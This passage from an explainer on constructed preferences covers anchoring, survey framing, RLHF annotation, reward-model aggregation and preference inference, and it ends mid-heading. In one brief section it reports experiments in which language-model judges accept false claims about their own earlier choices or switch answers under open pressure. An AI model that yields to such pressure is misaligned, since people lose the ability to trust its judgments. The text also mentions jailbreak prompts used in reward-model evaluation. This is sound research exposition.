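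In another experiment, participants bid in small groups for the chance to be paid to listen. Bids within each group moved closer together, but they stayed far higher in groups that had started with a $1 anchor than in groups that had started with a 10-cent anchor. People in a market can therefore agree on a price that came from an arbitrary number, which is another reason to doubt that markets simply reveal preferences.

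In a version of the experiment with longer noises, participants also ranked the noise against other annoyances, such as missing a bus or having a blood test, and the anchor had no detectable effect on this ranking. They apparently knew how much they disliked the noise but not how much money would make up for it. Anchors also affected a choice that didn't involve money, between enduring the noise and drinking a mixture of Gatorade and vinegar. People who first considered one minute of noise would later endure 82 seconds on average to avoid the drink, while those who first considered three minutes would endure 162. This fits the raw-materials hypothesis, if we add that people often lack a rate of exchange between one thing they care about and another.

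Showing that no preference exists before it is asked for requires stronger evidence. *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, offers some, arguing that people sometimes don't know whether an experience is good or bad even after sampling it. Students who were first asked whether they would pay to hear Ariely read poetry tended to offer money for it, while students who were first asked whether they would listen if paid tended to ask for money. But a poetry reading by a professor could be both amusing and embarrassing, and each question may have brought one of these to mind. The students may therefore have already had conflicting reasons to want and to avoid the reading before they were asked.

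Researchers disagree about how strong the effects of anchors are. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated the first noise experiment with 116 students in Bologna. Students who first considered 50 cents asked for 29% more than those who first considered 10 cents, about half the original difference. Chance could easily have produced this gap (p = 0.25). The original analysis had capped very high answers, and the gap vanished when Maniadis and colleagues left them uncapped. The original data no longer exist, which makes a direct comparison difficult.

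Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, replied that this experiment was too imprecise to count as a failed replication. Nearly half of the students' prices were 10 cents or less, so a low anchor had little room to reduce them, and the results were compatible with either no effect or a sizable one. Maniadis and two other colleagues later pooled 53 studies of anchors and prices and found a moderate effect, smaller than early studies had reported. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis that also covers other kinds of judgment, finds a large effect overall but a reduced or absent one when the anchor is a random number. Social security digits are close to random, so the threefold differences in the original study are probably at the high end.

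### Why consistency is weak evidence

Even a modest effect raises a problem for anyone who infers preferences from consistent answers. Ariely and colleagues give the example of a shopper who would pay somewhere between $5 and $30 for an ordinary wine and between $10 and $50 for a rare one. Asked whether she would pay $25, she could say yes or no for either bottle. Suppose she says yes for the ordinary one. If someone then asks about the rare wine at $25, she will say yes again, and any prices she names later will be above $25, with the rare wine higher. If she remembers all her answers and accepts transitivity, she will never contradict herself. An economist could fit a utility function to her answers, but the level of her prices would still come from the first question.

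Consistency can also arise without memory. Gary Becker pointed out in 1962 that shoppers who picked at random from everything they could afford would still, as a group, buy less of a product when its price rose, because they could afford less of it. Their purchases would look like the result of sensible preferences.

Inconsistent answers are more informative than consistent ones. We know from Ruth's reversal that her answers could not both be accurate. If they had agreed, she might have had the ordering all along, or she might have remembered her first answer and kept to it. Agreement is better evidence of a prior preference when the questions take different forms and she can't work out one answer from another.

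### Opinions on electric power

Pollsters found a similar problem when they interviewed the same people more than once. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse published an analysis of American voters who had been interviewed in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical issue, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, when 10 in 20 would have done so by chance. On the question of whether the government should leave things like electric power and housing to private business, people's answers agreed about as much over four years as over two. They should have agreed less over four years if people had been changing their minds gradually. Converse concluded that a minority had a steady view and that the rest answered more or less at random, giving what he called non-attitudes.

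This is close to the nothing-at-all hypothesis, but the noisy-report hypothesis can explain the same figures. Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that if everyone had a fixed opinion and vague questions added random error, answers would also agree as well over four years as over two. Repeating a question therefore can't by itself show whether someone who gives unstable answers has an underlying opinion.

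John Zaller's sampling model, which he set out most fully in 1992, is a version of the raw-materials hypothesis. On his account, most people have many considerations about an issue, some of them conflicting, rather than a single opinion, and they answer by averaging the ones that come to mind. When Zaller and Stanley Feldman asked people what they had been thinking about as they answered, many mentioned reasons on both sides, and these people gave less stable answers.

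The model also explains why the order of questions matters. In a 1948 survey, about 37% of Americans said the United States should let Communist reporters in when they were asked this first, and 73% said so when they had first been asked whether the Soviet Union should let American reporters in. The earlier question presumably made people think of fairness. They may have cared about both fairness and the danger of Communism all along without having decided how to weigh one against the other.

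### The case for inherent preferences

The marketing scholar Itamar Simonson argued in 2008 that researchers had exaggerated how much people construct their preferences. Experimenters usually pick options that are nearly tied, like the two casino bets, and then look for a change in wording or context that changes which one people choose. Few people would choose a noisy apartment over an otherwise identical quiet one because of the order of the questions, but experimenters don't test choices like that.

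Simonson also proposed that people have inherent preferences, stable dispositions that context doesn't create and that may lie dormant until someone encounters the right object. In his example, a shopper may have no idea whether she wants a soft, medium or firm pillow, and a salesperson could easily influence her answer. After a few nights she will know which one suits her neck, regardless of what the salesperson said.

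This is a good objection to treating every unstable answer as a sign that there was no preference to find. It suggests that an agent should sometimes let its principal try things instead of asking more questions. But the argument is strongest where experience can settle the matter. Ruth can't live through a year on each health plan and then choose, and even if she could, she would still have to decide how much money her doctor is worth. Inherent preferences are also hard to test, because a person who comes to like something may have had the disposition all along or may have got used to it.

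### Who should get the kidney

In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2026), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues measured how stable people's moral preferences are over days. Participants read about two imaginary patients and decided which should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in, for example, how many children depended on them, how many years of life they would gain, and how much they used to drink. Each session had 60 decisions. Six pairs of patients came up twice in every session, in a different layout each time. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks.

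On average, people departed from their usual answer to a repeated pair 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were steadiest when seven of the eight facts favored the same patient, and less steady when the facts were split between the two. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would depart from their majority answer about 34% to 38% of the time, so even the hardest pairs did not produce random answers. The public may be less consistent than these figures suggest, because the analysis leaves out people who failed attention checks or dropped out early.

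People who weighed more of the facts changed their answers more often, and so, to a smaller degree, did people who took longer to decide, so carelessness alone doesn't explain the instability. The raw-materials hypothesis predicts this pattern, since these people had more conflicting considerations to combine. Many participants also came to rely more heavily on the one fact that mattered most to them, perhaps because they were tired or because they were working out what they believed. Keswani and colleagues say that choices alone can't distinguish these explanations, although an agent should probably ignore changes caused by tiredness and follow those that come from working out a belief.

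### Which preferences are found and which are built

No single hypothesis fits all of this evidence. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, suggest that people construct preferences when they are new to a subject and develop stable ones with experience. In one of their studies, 84 students learned about unpleasant sounds that differed in loudness, length and reward. Some read descriptions, some also listened, some made easy choices in which one option was plainly worse, and some made hard choices with trade-offs. All then chose among new sounds. The students who had practiced on hard choices developed stable preferences fastest.

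An agent is most likely to find an existing preference when its principal has faced the same decision many times and experienced the results. Someone who has bought coffee every morning for ten years knows how she takes it, and rewording the question is unlikely to change her mind. That preference may have begun as an arbitrary choice, but by now it exists before anyone asks. A person also usually has a preference already when one option is better in every way that matters to her, even if the options are new to her.

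People are more likely to build a preference on the spot when the decision is new, involves their values, and requires them to trade one kind of good for another, especially if they will get little feedback. They can also do so when the product is familiar. The business students knew what chocolates and keyboards were, but a random number could still affect what they would pay.

Most real decisions involve both preferences that already exist and preferences that are formed when someone asks. Ruth's assistant can reasonably assume that she already wanted to keep her doctor and have smaller bills before it asked. But she has probably never had to decide how many dollars a month keeping her doctor is worth to her, and the choice between the plans depends on that figure.

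## What a reward model learns from constructed answers

Ruth's assistant could at least detect that her answers conflicted, because it had asked her in two ways. A reward model usually has less information. Its developers may collect only one comparison of each pair of replies, and then the data can't show whether another form of the question would have produced a different answer.

### Two questions and one score

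Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot how to end her lease early. Reply x is detailed and useful but makes one doubtful claim about the law, while reply y is short and safe. Some annotators answer "Which reply would you keep?", and 80% keep x. Others answer "Which reply would you discard?", and 70% discard x, perhaps because they look for faults first, as query theory predicts. So only 30% of the second group prefer x, although the two questions are equivalent.

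If a share *p* of annotators prefer x, the Bradley-Terry formula implies this gap between the scores:

r(x) − r(y) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The gap is 1.39 for the "keep" question and −0.85 for the "discard" question. If the developers pool equal numbers of both labels, 55% favor x and the gap is 0.20. Other mixtures give other values:

| Share of labels from "keep" | Share preferring x | Learned gap |
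| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 30% | −0.85 |
| 20% | 40% | −0.41 |
| 40% | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.41 |
| 80% | 70% | 0.85 |
| 100% | 80% | 1.39 |

The sign flips once the "keep" question supplies fewer than 40% of the labels. The interface's designer therefore decides, perhaps unknowingly, whether the chatbot learns to write replies like x or like y. Designers can also do this on purpose. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025), training annotators shifted their choices, and in some settings so did just rewording the question, although the annotators had all learned the same scoring rules.

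Collecting more labels only gives the developers a more precise measurement of their own mixture. With 100 labels from an even mix, the gap of 0.20 has a standard error of about 0.20, so its sign is uncertain. With 10,000 labels, the standard error falls to 0.02.

The usual test of a reward model would not expose the problem either. Developers hold back some comparisons from training and count how often the model predicts the annotators' choices. If 70% of the labels in both the training and test data come from the "keep" question, a model that ranks x first is right 65% of the time, the most any fixed ranking can achieve. For people who were asked the "discard" question, it would be right 30% of the time.

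These numbers are hypothetical, but developers do use question formats that give different results. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, compared two common ones on 500 pairs of replies. Annotators either scored each reply from 1 to 7 or picked the better of the two, with ties allowed. The two methods gave the same result for only 41% of the pairs. Most of the mismatches involved a tie under one method only. When both methods produced a winner, the winners differed about a third of the time (14% of all pairs).

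Part of this is ordinary disagreement between people, since a fourth annotator matched the majority of three others only 63% of the time even when all four made comparisons. But some of the annotators' explanations suggest that the method mattered too. In one case, those who compared the replies liked the denser one and found the other dull, while those who scored them separately marked the denser one down for not following the instructions.

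The form of the question also affected which trained system looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 replies from a small language model. When people judged the results by comparison, the comparison-trained model raised the win rate against a reference system by 11.2 percentage points, and the score-trained model raised it by 5.3. When people scored each reply separately, the gains were 4.3 points for the comparison-trained model and 5.0 for the score-trained model, so the comparison-trained model's large advantage disappeared.

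### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as anything that affects an annotator's answer but does not reach the reward model. Examples include a frame, the annotator's identity, her passing errors, and the day of the week. The value of a reply *a* is then u(a, z), where *z* is the hidden context. The reward model's score can depend only on *a*, so training has to combine the different values of *z* in some way.

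They prove which way it is. Given unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the Bradley-Terry scores rank the replies by their Borda count:

BC(a) = the average, over the other replies b, of P(a ≻ b)

The name "Borda count" comes from a voting rule in which a candidate earns a point for every rival a voter ranks below her. With two replies, the one most annotators prefer has the higher Borda count, as in the lease example. With three or more, the order of x and y can depend on the other replies in the data.

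Suppose the developers add a third reply, w, which is as safe as y but less clear. One form of the question supplies 60% of the labels and leads annotators to rank x first, then y, then w. The other form supplies 40% and leads them to rank y first, then w, then x.

| | Wins against x | Wins against y | Wins against w | Borda count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| y | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
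| w | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Reply y now gets the highest score. It leads x by 0.31, so the model predicts that 58% of annotators prefer y to x, although 60% prefer x. Without w in the data, x would have come first. Designers can thus change the learned ranking by choosing which replies to include, as well as by changing the wording of the question.

The Borda count also ignores how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and find information about grants for low-income students slightly annoying, while a minority needs it badly. Answers without the information win more comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

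The same thing can happen between frames. If annotators find x slightly better under one frame and worse under the other, their comparisons are the same whether they find it a little worse or disastrous. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, for this reason, no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the ranking by average value, even with unlimited data. Constructed preferences add a further difficulty, because an average over frames depends on how often each frame occurs, which the designers decide.

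HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, is a real example of pooling. For half of its comparisons, annotators picked the more helpful and honest reply, and for the other half they picked the more harmless one. Conflicts between the two halves are not framing effects, because these are different questions rather than equivalent forms of one. But a reward model trained on both halves isn't given the question annotators answered, so the problem from the lease example arises here too. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both, and tested them on jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply.

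| Training data | Prefers the harmful reply to a jailbreak prompt | Agrees with annotators about which reply is more helpful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helpful half | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmless half | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both halves | 25.1% | 68.2% |

### Which answers count as preferences

Pooling would matter less if most annotators had settled views that any reasonable question would bring out, but Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that most do. They divide annotators' answers into four kinds and propose tests to tell the kinds apart.

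| Kind of answer | What lies behind it | Test | What to do with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-attitude | No preference | Repeat the question later | Leave it out or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgment based on whatever stood out at the time | Put the question in other words | Improve the question and interpret the answer with care |
| Measurement artifact | Inattention, or confusion about the task or the scale | Reverse the order of the options, and look for high scores on obvious failures | Fix the task or screen the annotators |
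| Genuine preference | A real view, though not always a settled one | See whether the answer survives the other tests | Train on it |

None of these tests detects an annotator who takes "helpful" to mean comforting when others take it to mean informative, because she can apply her own reading consistently. Repeating a question also doesn't neatly separate non-attitudes from constructed preferences, because, as the kidney decisions suggested, an unstable answer can come from someone with many considerations rather than none. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore also look at the content and infer a non-attitude when they can't think of any preference a person might have about it.

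Ghafouri and colleagues applied their approach to two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' replies, and in PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers looked for pairs of very similar items that the same person had rated, and called the ratings inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points.

| Dataset | Pairs of ratings | Inconsistent | Rate for the median annotator |
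| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PRISM | 683 | 19.9% | 56.4% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 35.7% | 36.7% |

In a wider search of PRISM, covering about 44,000 pairs, the rate was 55%, much closer to the median annotator's. But a person can have good reasons to rate similar items differently. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, only 65 involved the same reply to the same prompt. The PluriHarms figures come from seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues themselves judged one prompt more harmful than the other in four of them.

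The cleanest evidence from PRISM is 44 cases in which someone scored the same model's identical replies to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. The average difference was 35 points. One annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In another case, an annotator scored a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. One can see such an answer as balanced or as evasive.

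Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts (including a score of 91 for a reply that only repeated the prompt), and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. The sample is small, and because it contains only inconsistent answers, it can't show how common non-attitudes are among annotators' answers in general. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings and other pleasantries as non-attitudes, but their method nearly guarantees this, since they assume that nobody could have a preference about a greeting.

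PluriHarms can be used to test whether wording affects ratings, because three of the seven pairs made the same request in different words. In 16.7% of these cases, an annotator's two ratings were more than 30 points apart. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

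The averages matter more for a reward model than these individual swings. For two of the pairs, more than a fifth of annotators rated the two versions over 30 points apart. In one of these pairs, about finding weaknesses in an app, the versions averaged 48 and 49, so the differences canceled out. The two versions of the reactor request averaged 80 and 65. Only the reactor request shows the kind of error that remains in a large sample, though some annotators may have thought that "ignoring alarms" really did make it worse.

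One response is to drop inconsistent annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues measured consistency by comparing how much each person's harm ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, with how much they varied within random groups of prompts that the person had rated. The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. The researchers then simulated projects in which five annotators vote on whether a prompt is harmful, and they report that leaving out the less consistent annotators flipped the majority label for 18.6% of prompts.

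This measure doesn't use repeated questions, so a person who thinks one request about privacy is harmless and another is dangerous will look inconsistent for distinguishing between them. Votes among five people also flip easily. In an appendix, 17 prompts changed label when only the more consistent half voted, but 11 changed label when only the less consistent half did. A changed label isn't necessarily a better one, either. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves the reward model, and nobody has yet shown that it does. They estimate that their simplest test, repeating 5% of the questions, would add $250 to the cost of a $5,000 project.

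### Annotators who defend the reply they rejected

Annotators may not hold their choices firmly. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people each compare 20 pairs of chatbot replies. After half of the comparisons, a new page showed the reply they had picked and asked them to explain the choice. Four times per person, Wu secretly showed the rejected reply instead, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." The method comes from earlier experiments on choice blindness, in which people often failed to notice that an experimenter had swapped the face they had chosen. The annotators objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, missing 91% of them, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

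Some of them had kept track of their choice. The explanation described the reply that the annotator had really picked in 69 cases and the reply on the screen in 42, and it was too vague to tell in the other 71. Some annotators may have noticed the swap and said nothing. Even an annotator who missed it may have had a good reason for her original choice, and an ordinary project would have recorded that choice without asking for an explanation. The experiment shows that people will often justify a choice they did not make, but it does not estimate how many labels are wrong.

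Developers increasingly use language models as judges in place of annotators, so Wu also tested fifteen models. Each judge compared 200 pairs and gave its reasons. Wu then falsely told it that it had preferred the other reply and asked it to elaborate. Nine judges accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. Some apparently relied on the reasons they had just written to reject it. When Wu had the judges first answer with only a letter and no reasons, four accepted the claim significantly more often, and the rate for DeepSeek-R1 rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

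Open pressure had a much larger effect. When Wu described the choice correctly but called the other reply much better and told the judge to reconsider, the median judge switched 91% of the time. The fifteen models, which include GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3, are far behind the best current ones, so these rates may be out of date. A developer can also avoid both problems by recording a judge's first answer and asking nothing further.

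Wu's remaining experiment measured how many wrong labels a reward model can tolerate. Wu swapped the winner and loser in a random share of the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF. The average score gap between the better and worse replies halved when the share reached 16% for a small reward model and 33% for a larger one. Accuracy on the test pairs fell only slightly. For the small model, it dropped by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels swapped and by 4.5 points with 30% swapped.

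The arithmetic of the lease example shows why. If a share *p* of annotators prefer x and somebody swaps a random share *s* of the labels, the share that appears to prefer x is

p′ = (1 − s)p + s(1 − p)

With *p* at 80% and *s* at 30%, this gives 62%, and the gap between the scores falls from 1.39 to 0.49. But x still scores higher, and accuracy depends only on which reply scores higher. With enough data, random swaps can't reverse the order of two replies until they affect half of the labels. When Wu swapped half, using the reward model to pick the best of 64 replies worked no better than picking at random. Yet the model's scores for its picks kept rising as it chose from more replies, so the scores didn't reveal the failure.

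Random swaps represent constructed answers imperfectly, because using them presupposes that each pair has a correct label to reverse, and because they favor neither reply. A frame, however, pushes answers about certain kinds of reply in one direction. In the lease example, the "discard" question reversed the ranking even though every label correctly recorded what an annotator chose.

Wu came closer to this by swapping the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps in score, where the reasons on each side are probably most evenly balanced. This changed the small model's ranking on 40% of the test pairs, compared with 20% for the same number of random swaps. Swapping all the close calls is still cruder than introducing a new frame, which would affect some of them but not others.

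### What a better noise model can fix

The standard reply to these findings is that human labels have always been noisy and statisticians know how to handle noise. Developers can collect more labels, estimate a separate error rate for each annotator and each item, or use training methods that tolerate wrong labels.

For random error this is right. If developers know that 30% of the labels are wrong at random, they can work backward from the 62% in the lease example:

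p = (p′ − s) / (1 − 2s) = (0.62 − 0.30) / 0.40 = 0.80

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that if hidden context adds independent random error, with the same distribution for every reply, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average value. Frames also do little harm when they change only how strongly people favor a reply. If 95% of people prefer reply x to the alternative under one question and 85% do under another, x wins in any mixture of the two. Many comparisons are probably like this, because one reply is plainly better.

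The proof no longer applies when hidden context affects some replies more than others. Siththaranjan and colleagues simulated options with average values from 0 to 1. Options below 0.8 were always worth their average value, while the rest were equally likely to be worth double their average or nothing. An option with an average value of 0.9 should rank near the top, but it loses about half of its comparisons. It has the same Borda count as an option worth 0.4, and the learned scores closely followed the Borda count.

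Giving each annotator a separate error rate doesn't remove error that depends on the frame, because everyone who answers the "discard" question tends to lean the same way. Ghafouri and colleagues add that a general noise term blurs the important difference between an answer that contains no information about a person's values and one that is informative only if we know how the question was framed.

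Developers who record the frame can include it in the model, which would then learn a gap of 1.39 for the "keep" question and −0.85 for the "discard" question, both accurate predictions. Developers who have not recorded it can still look for signs of it. Siththaranjan and colleagues built reward models that give each reply a range of possible scores instead of a single one. When they trained one version on both halves of HH-RLHF, the replies accounted for 53% of the variation in scores, compared with 89% and 77% for the separate halves, a sign that something was missing from the data. When they ranked replies by the low end of their ranges, another version preferred the harmful reply on only 13.4% of the jailbreak prompts, compared with 25.1% for the ordinary reward model, and judged helpfulness nearly as well.

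Caution makes sense for jailbreak prompts, where a chatbot should avoid any reply that looks terrible by either standard. It helps less in the tenant's case, because x might mislead her about the law and y might leave out something she needs. The chatbot still has to send one of them, and even if a model has learned both gaps exactly, its developers still have to decide how much each question should count.

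## Attempts to recover one true ordering from inconsistent choices

If developers could find a single ordering behind the conflicting answers, they would not have to decide how much each question should count. If Ruth really prefers plan A and the pricing form misled her, her assistant can ignore her answers on that form. The most direct way to find such an ordering is to model people's errors and correct for them.

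### One behavior, several motives

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, analyze this approach in general terms. They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and a planner *p*, which turns a reward function into behavior. The planner contains all of her rationality and all of her biases. Her policy, π, specifies what she does in every situation:

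p(R) = π

An agent observes a person's policy π and must infer her reward function *R*. To make this as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that π is already fully known, so observing her longer would add no information.

Suppose Ruth's policy is to pick plan A when she sees the plans side by side and to put a higher price on plan B when she fills in the form. Many combinations of planner and reward produce this behavior.

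| Reading | What Ruth wants | How she acts on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rational | To favor A when choosing and B when pricing | She always does what she most wants |
| Anti-rational | To favor B when choosing and A when pricing | She always does what she least wants |
| Bare disposition | Nothing | She follows the two rules regardless |
| Pricing error | Plan A | She chooses well but gives money too much weight when pricing |
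| Choice error | Plan B | She prices well but gives her doctor too much weight when choosing |

Any behavior has a rational, an anti-rational and a bare-disposition reading. In the rational reading, the planner maximizes a reward that is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else. In the anti-rational reading, the planner minimizes the negative of that reward. In the bare-disposition reading, the planner ignores the reward and outputs the person's policy. Because this last planner produces the same behavior under every reward function, Ruth's behavior can't rule out any of them, including one on which she detests her doctor.

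An agent can't identify the sensible reading by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Any such program needs only a short addition to compute the person's policy, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. The three strange readings come close to this minimum because each consists of the policy plus a few lines of code. A sensible reading is longer because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation, such as how much more a random number affects what someone will pay for chocolate than for wine. Every sensible reading also has an opposite of nearly the same length, in which the signs of both the planner and the reward are reversed, so an agent that relies on simplicity can't tell what Ruth wants from what she wants to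 avoid.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove their claims about the strange readings and the opposites, but only for programming languages in which the extra lines are short. The restriction is needed because someone could invent a language that encodes the right answer as a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that sensible readings are longer, and they support this with arguments about how much detail human biases involve.

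Without some assumption about the planner, whatever the agent does, it would lose at least half as much as it possibly could under some reward function compatible with its observations. Yet people often work out what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, which they call normative because observation alone can't supply them. Asking a person to judge her own rationality doesn't remove the need for these assumptions, since people's judgments of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

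Ruth may still have a true reward function, but an agent that assumes she has one will infer one from her behavior whether or not she does.

### Learning the biases from data

In practice, researchers supply the missing assumption by naming a particular bias. The standard model of noisy choice allows only for random slips, so an agent that uses it will treat a mistake someone makes every time as a preference. Suppose a man gives costs and benefits that come after today only 70% of their full weight. Going to the gym takes 6 units of effort on the day and brings 8 units of health later.

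The day before: 0.7 × (8 − 6) = 1.4, so he plans to go

On the day: (0.7 × 8) − 6 = −0.4, so he stays at home

An agent that assumes people's only errors are slips will conclude from 30 missed visits that the gym-goer doesn't want to go. In 2015 work summarized by Armstrong and Mindermann, Owain Evans and colleagues instead inferred preferences together with specific biases, such as giving the future too little weight or planning only a few steps ahead. An agent using this method could estimate the 70% from the gym-goer's plans and actions, reset it to 100%, and conclude that he wants to go.

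But the 70% measures only the gap between his plans and his actions, and doesn't show which of them is the mistake. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) describes how some people trust the earlier choice because temptation had not yet affected it, while others trust the later one because we appreciate a reward properly only in the moment. Resetting the weight to 100% assumes that the earlier choice was right.

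Economists have proposed similar corrections. Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker considered a doctor who must pick a treatment for an unconscious patient and has only the patient's inconsistent answers to an old survey. As Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) explain in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, the doctor would fit a model in which the patient distorts probabilities and gives losses extra weight. She would then remove both features from the model, as expected utility theory requires, and use the corrected model to choose the treatment.

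Such a correction assumes that owners in the coffee mug experiments overvalue their mugs. In one experiment, the median owner wanted $7.12 to give up a mug, while the median person choosing between a mug and cash valued it at $3.12. If losses count 2.3 times as much as gains, removing the extra weight lowers the owners' price to about $3.12. Infante and colleagues agree that the gap looks irrational, but point out that this doesn't tell us whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

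Other researchers have tried to learn the planner instead of specifying it. Armstrong and Mindermann call a 2019 attempt promising. It starts with a flexible planner that is close to noisily rational and adjusts it to fit the behavior of a systematically irrational agent. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes collecting behavior on tasks where researchers already know the reward, and training a model to infer rewards directly from behavior. For example, researchers could tell people which object to fetch and record how they do it, so that the model learns to recognize the goal even when someone takes a clumsy route. This is probably the best way to learn biases when somebody can supply the right answers for training, but researchers can't look up how many dollars a month Ruth's doctor is worth to her.

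A close fit to the data can't solve this problem. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that if a person has some chance of taking every available action, her behavior matches the noisily rational pursuit of some reward. For a single choice, we can set each option's reward to the logarithm of its probability. In the lease example, this produces the gap of 1.39 for the "keep" question, regardless of why people kept the reply. The model therefore fits just as well when people aren't noisily rational, but the reward it yields may then differ from their actual reward.

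*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that a learned reward can carry over to new environments, even if the data do not fully determine it, provided that the original environments differ in the right way. Results of this kind assume a known planner. Without one, watching Ruth in more settings wouldn't separate her wants from her errors, because Armstrong and Mindermann's agent already knows what she would do in every situation and still can't tell them apart.

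Earlier work on biases assumed that a person's way of acting is fixed over time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) instead studies someone who is still learning how to act. This makes the model of behavior more realistic, but the aim is still to recover a reward function.

### Keeping what every frame agrees on

On Bernheim and Rangel's view, an agent should respect choices because they are choices, not because they reveal a hidden reward or anything else. They describe each decision by the options available and an "ancillary condition", which is roughly a frame. A person unambiguously chooses x over y, written x P* y, if, under all frames that count, she never chooses y when x is available.

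Suppose a person ranks three options in the order a, b, c under frame 1 and b, a, c under frame 2, and always takes the highest-ranked one available.

| Options available | Choice under frame 1 | Choice under frame 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a and b | a | b |
| a and c | a | a |
| b and c | b | b |
| a, b and c | a | b |

She never chooses c when she could have a or b, so a P* c and b P* c. She sometimes chooses a over b and sometimes b over a, so P* ranks neither above the other. An agent acting for her can rule out c but has no basis for choosing between a and b.

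Adding a frame can remove judgments but never restore them.

| Frames that count | Judgments that survive | Options the agent can't rule out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frame 1 (a, b, c) | a beats b, a beats c, b beats c | a |
| Frames 1 and 2 (b, a, c) | a beats c, b beats c | a, b |
| Frames 1 to 3 (a, c, b) | a beats c | a, b |
| Frames 1 to 4 (c, b, a) | None | a, b, c |

With ten options there are 45 pairs to compare. If frames produced completely unrelated rankings, two frames would agree on about 22 pairs, and all five of a set of five would agree on only about three. Real frames agree far more often, especially when one option is clearly better. But the decisions that need a careful agent are often close ones, where frames are most likely to disagree.

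The judgments that survive never form a cycle, however erratic the person's choices are. Suppose that a P* b, b P* c and c P* a. Offered all three, she has to choose one, but she never chooses b when a is available, c when b is available, or a when c is available. Such a cycle is therefore impossible, so nobody can use these judgments to run a money pump on the agent.

The relation handles arbitrary anchors in the same way. If anchors can move the price a listener demands to hear an unpleasant noise between 40 and 60 cents, an agent can accept any offer above 60 cents on her behalf and turn down any offer below 40. Between those amounts, the agent can't tell from her choices whether to accept.

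Someone also has to decide which features of a decision are frames and which belong to the options. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would stay the same if another person made the decision. A red car is still red when an agent picks it, so color belongs to the option. When the buyer decides, and what number she happened to see beforehand, are frames because they change when an agent decides for her. This test is useful for agents, although Bernheim and Rangel accept that analysts will sometimes draw the line differently.

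If Ruth would take either insurance plan over nothing however the assistant asked, the relation might rule out leaving her uninsured, but it would not settle which plan the assistant should pick. Infante and colleagues call the basic criterion "rather unhelpful" for this reason. Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, thinks such gaps can be a strength. If a person has no settled view about two options, a method that leaves them unranked describes her more accurately than one that ranks them.

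Bernheim and Rangel would fill some of the gaps by discarding choices that people made without understanding their options. They mention American visitors to Britain who look left before crossing a road and step in front of a car coming from the right. The visitors didn't know the car was there, so their choice doesn't show that they wanted to be hit. Evidence about attention, memory or eyesight can justify discarding a choice like this without any view about what the person ought to want.

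That justification doesn't apply when the person understood both questions, as Ruth did. In the example with three options, discarding frame 1 makes b best, and discarding frame 2 makes a best. Whoever decides which frame to discard therefore decides what the agent will do, and needs a view about which considerations deserve more weight. Bernheim and Rangel consider letting the person pick the frame herself. But her pick is another choice that may depend on how someone asks, and treating it as decisive would need its own justification.

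### People whose choices don't depend on the frame

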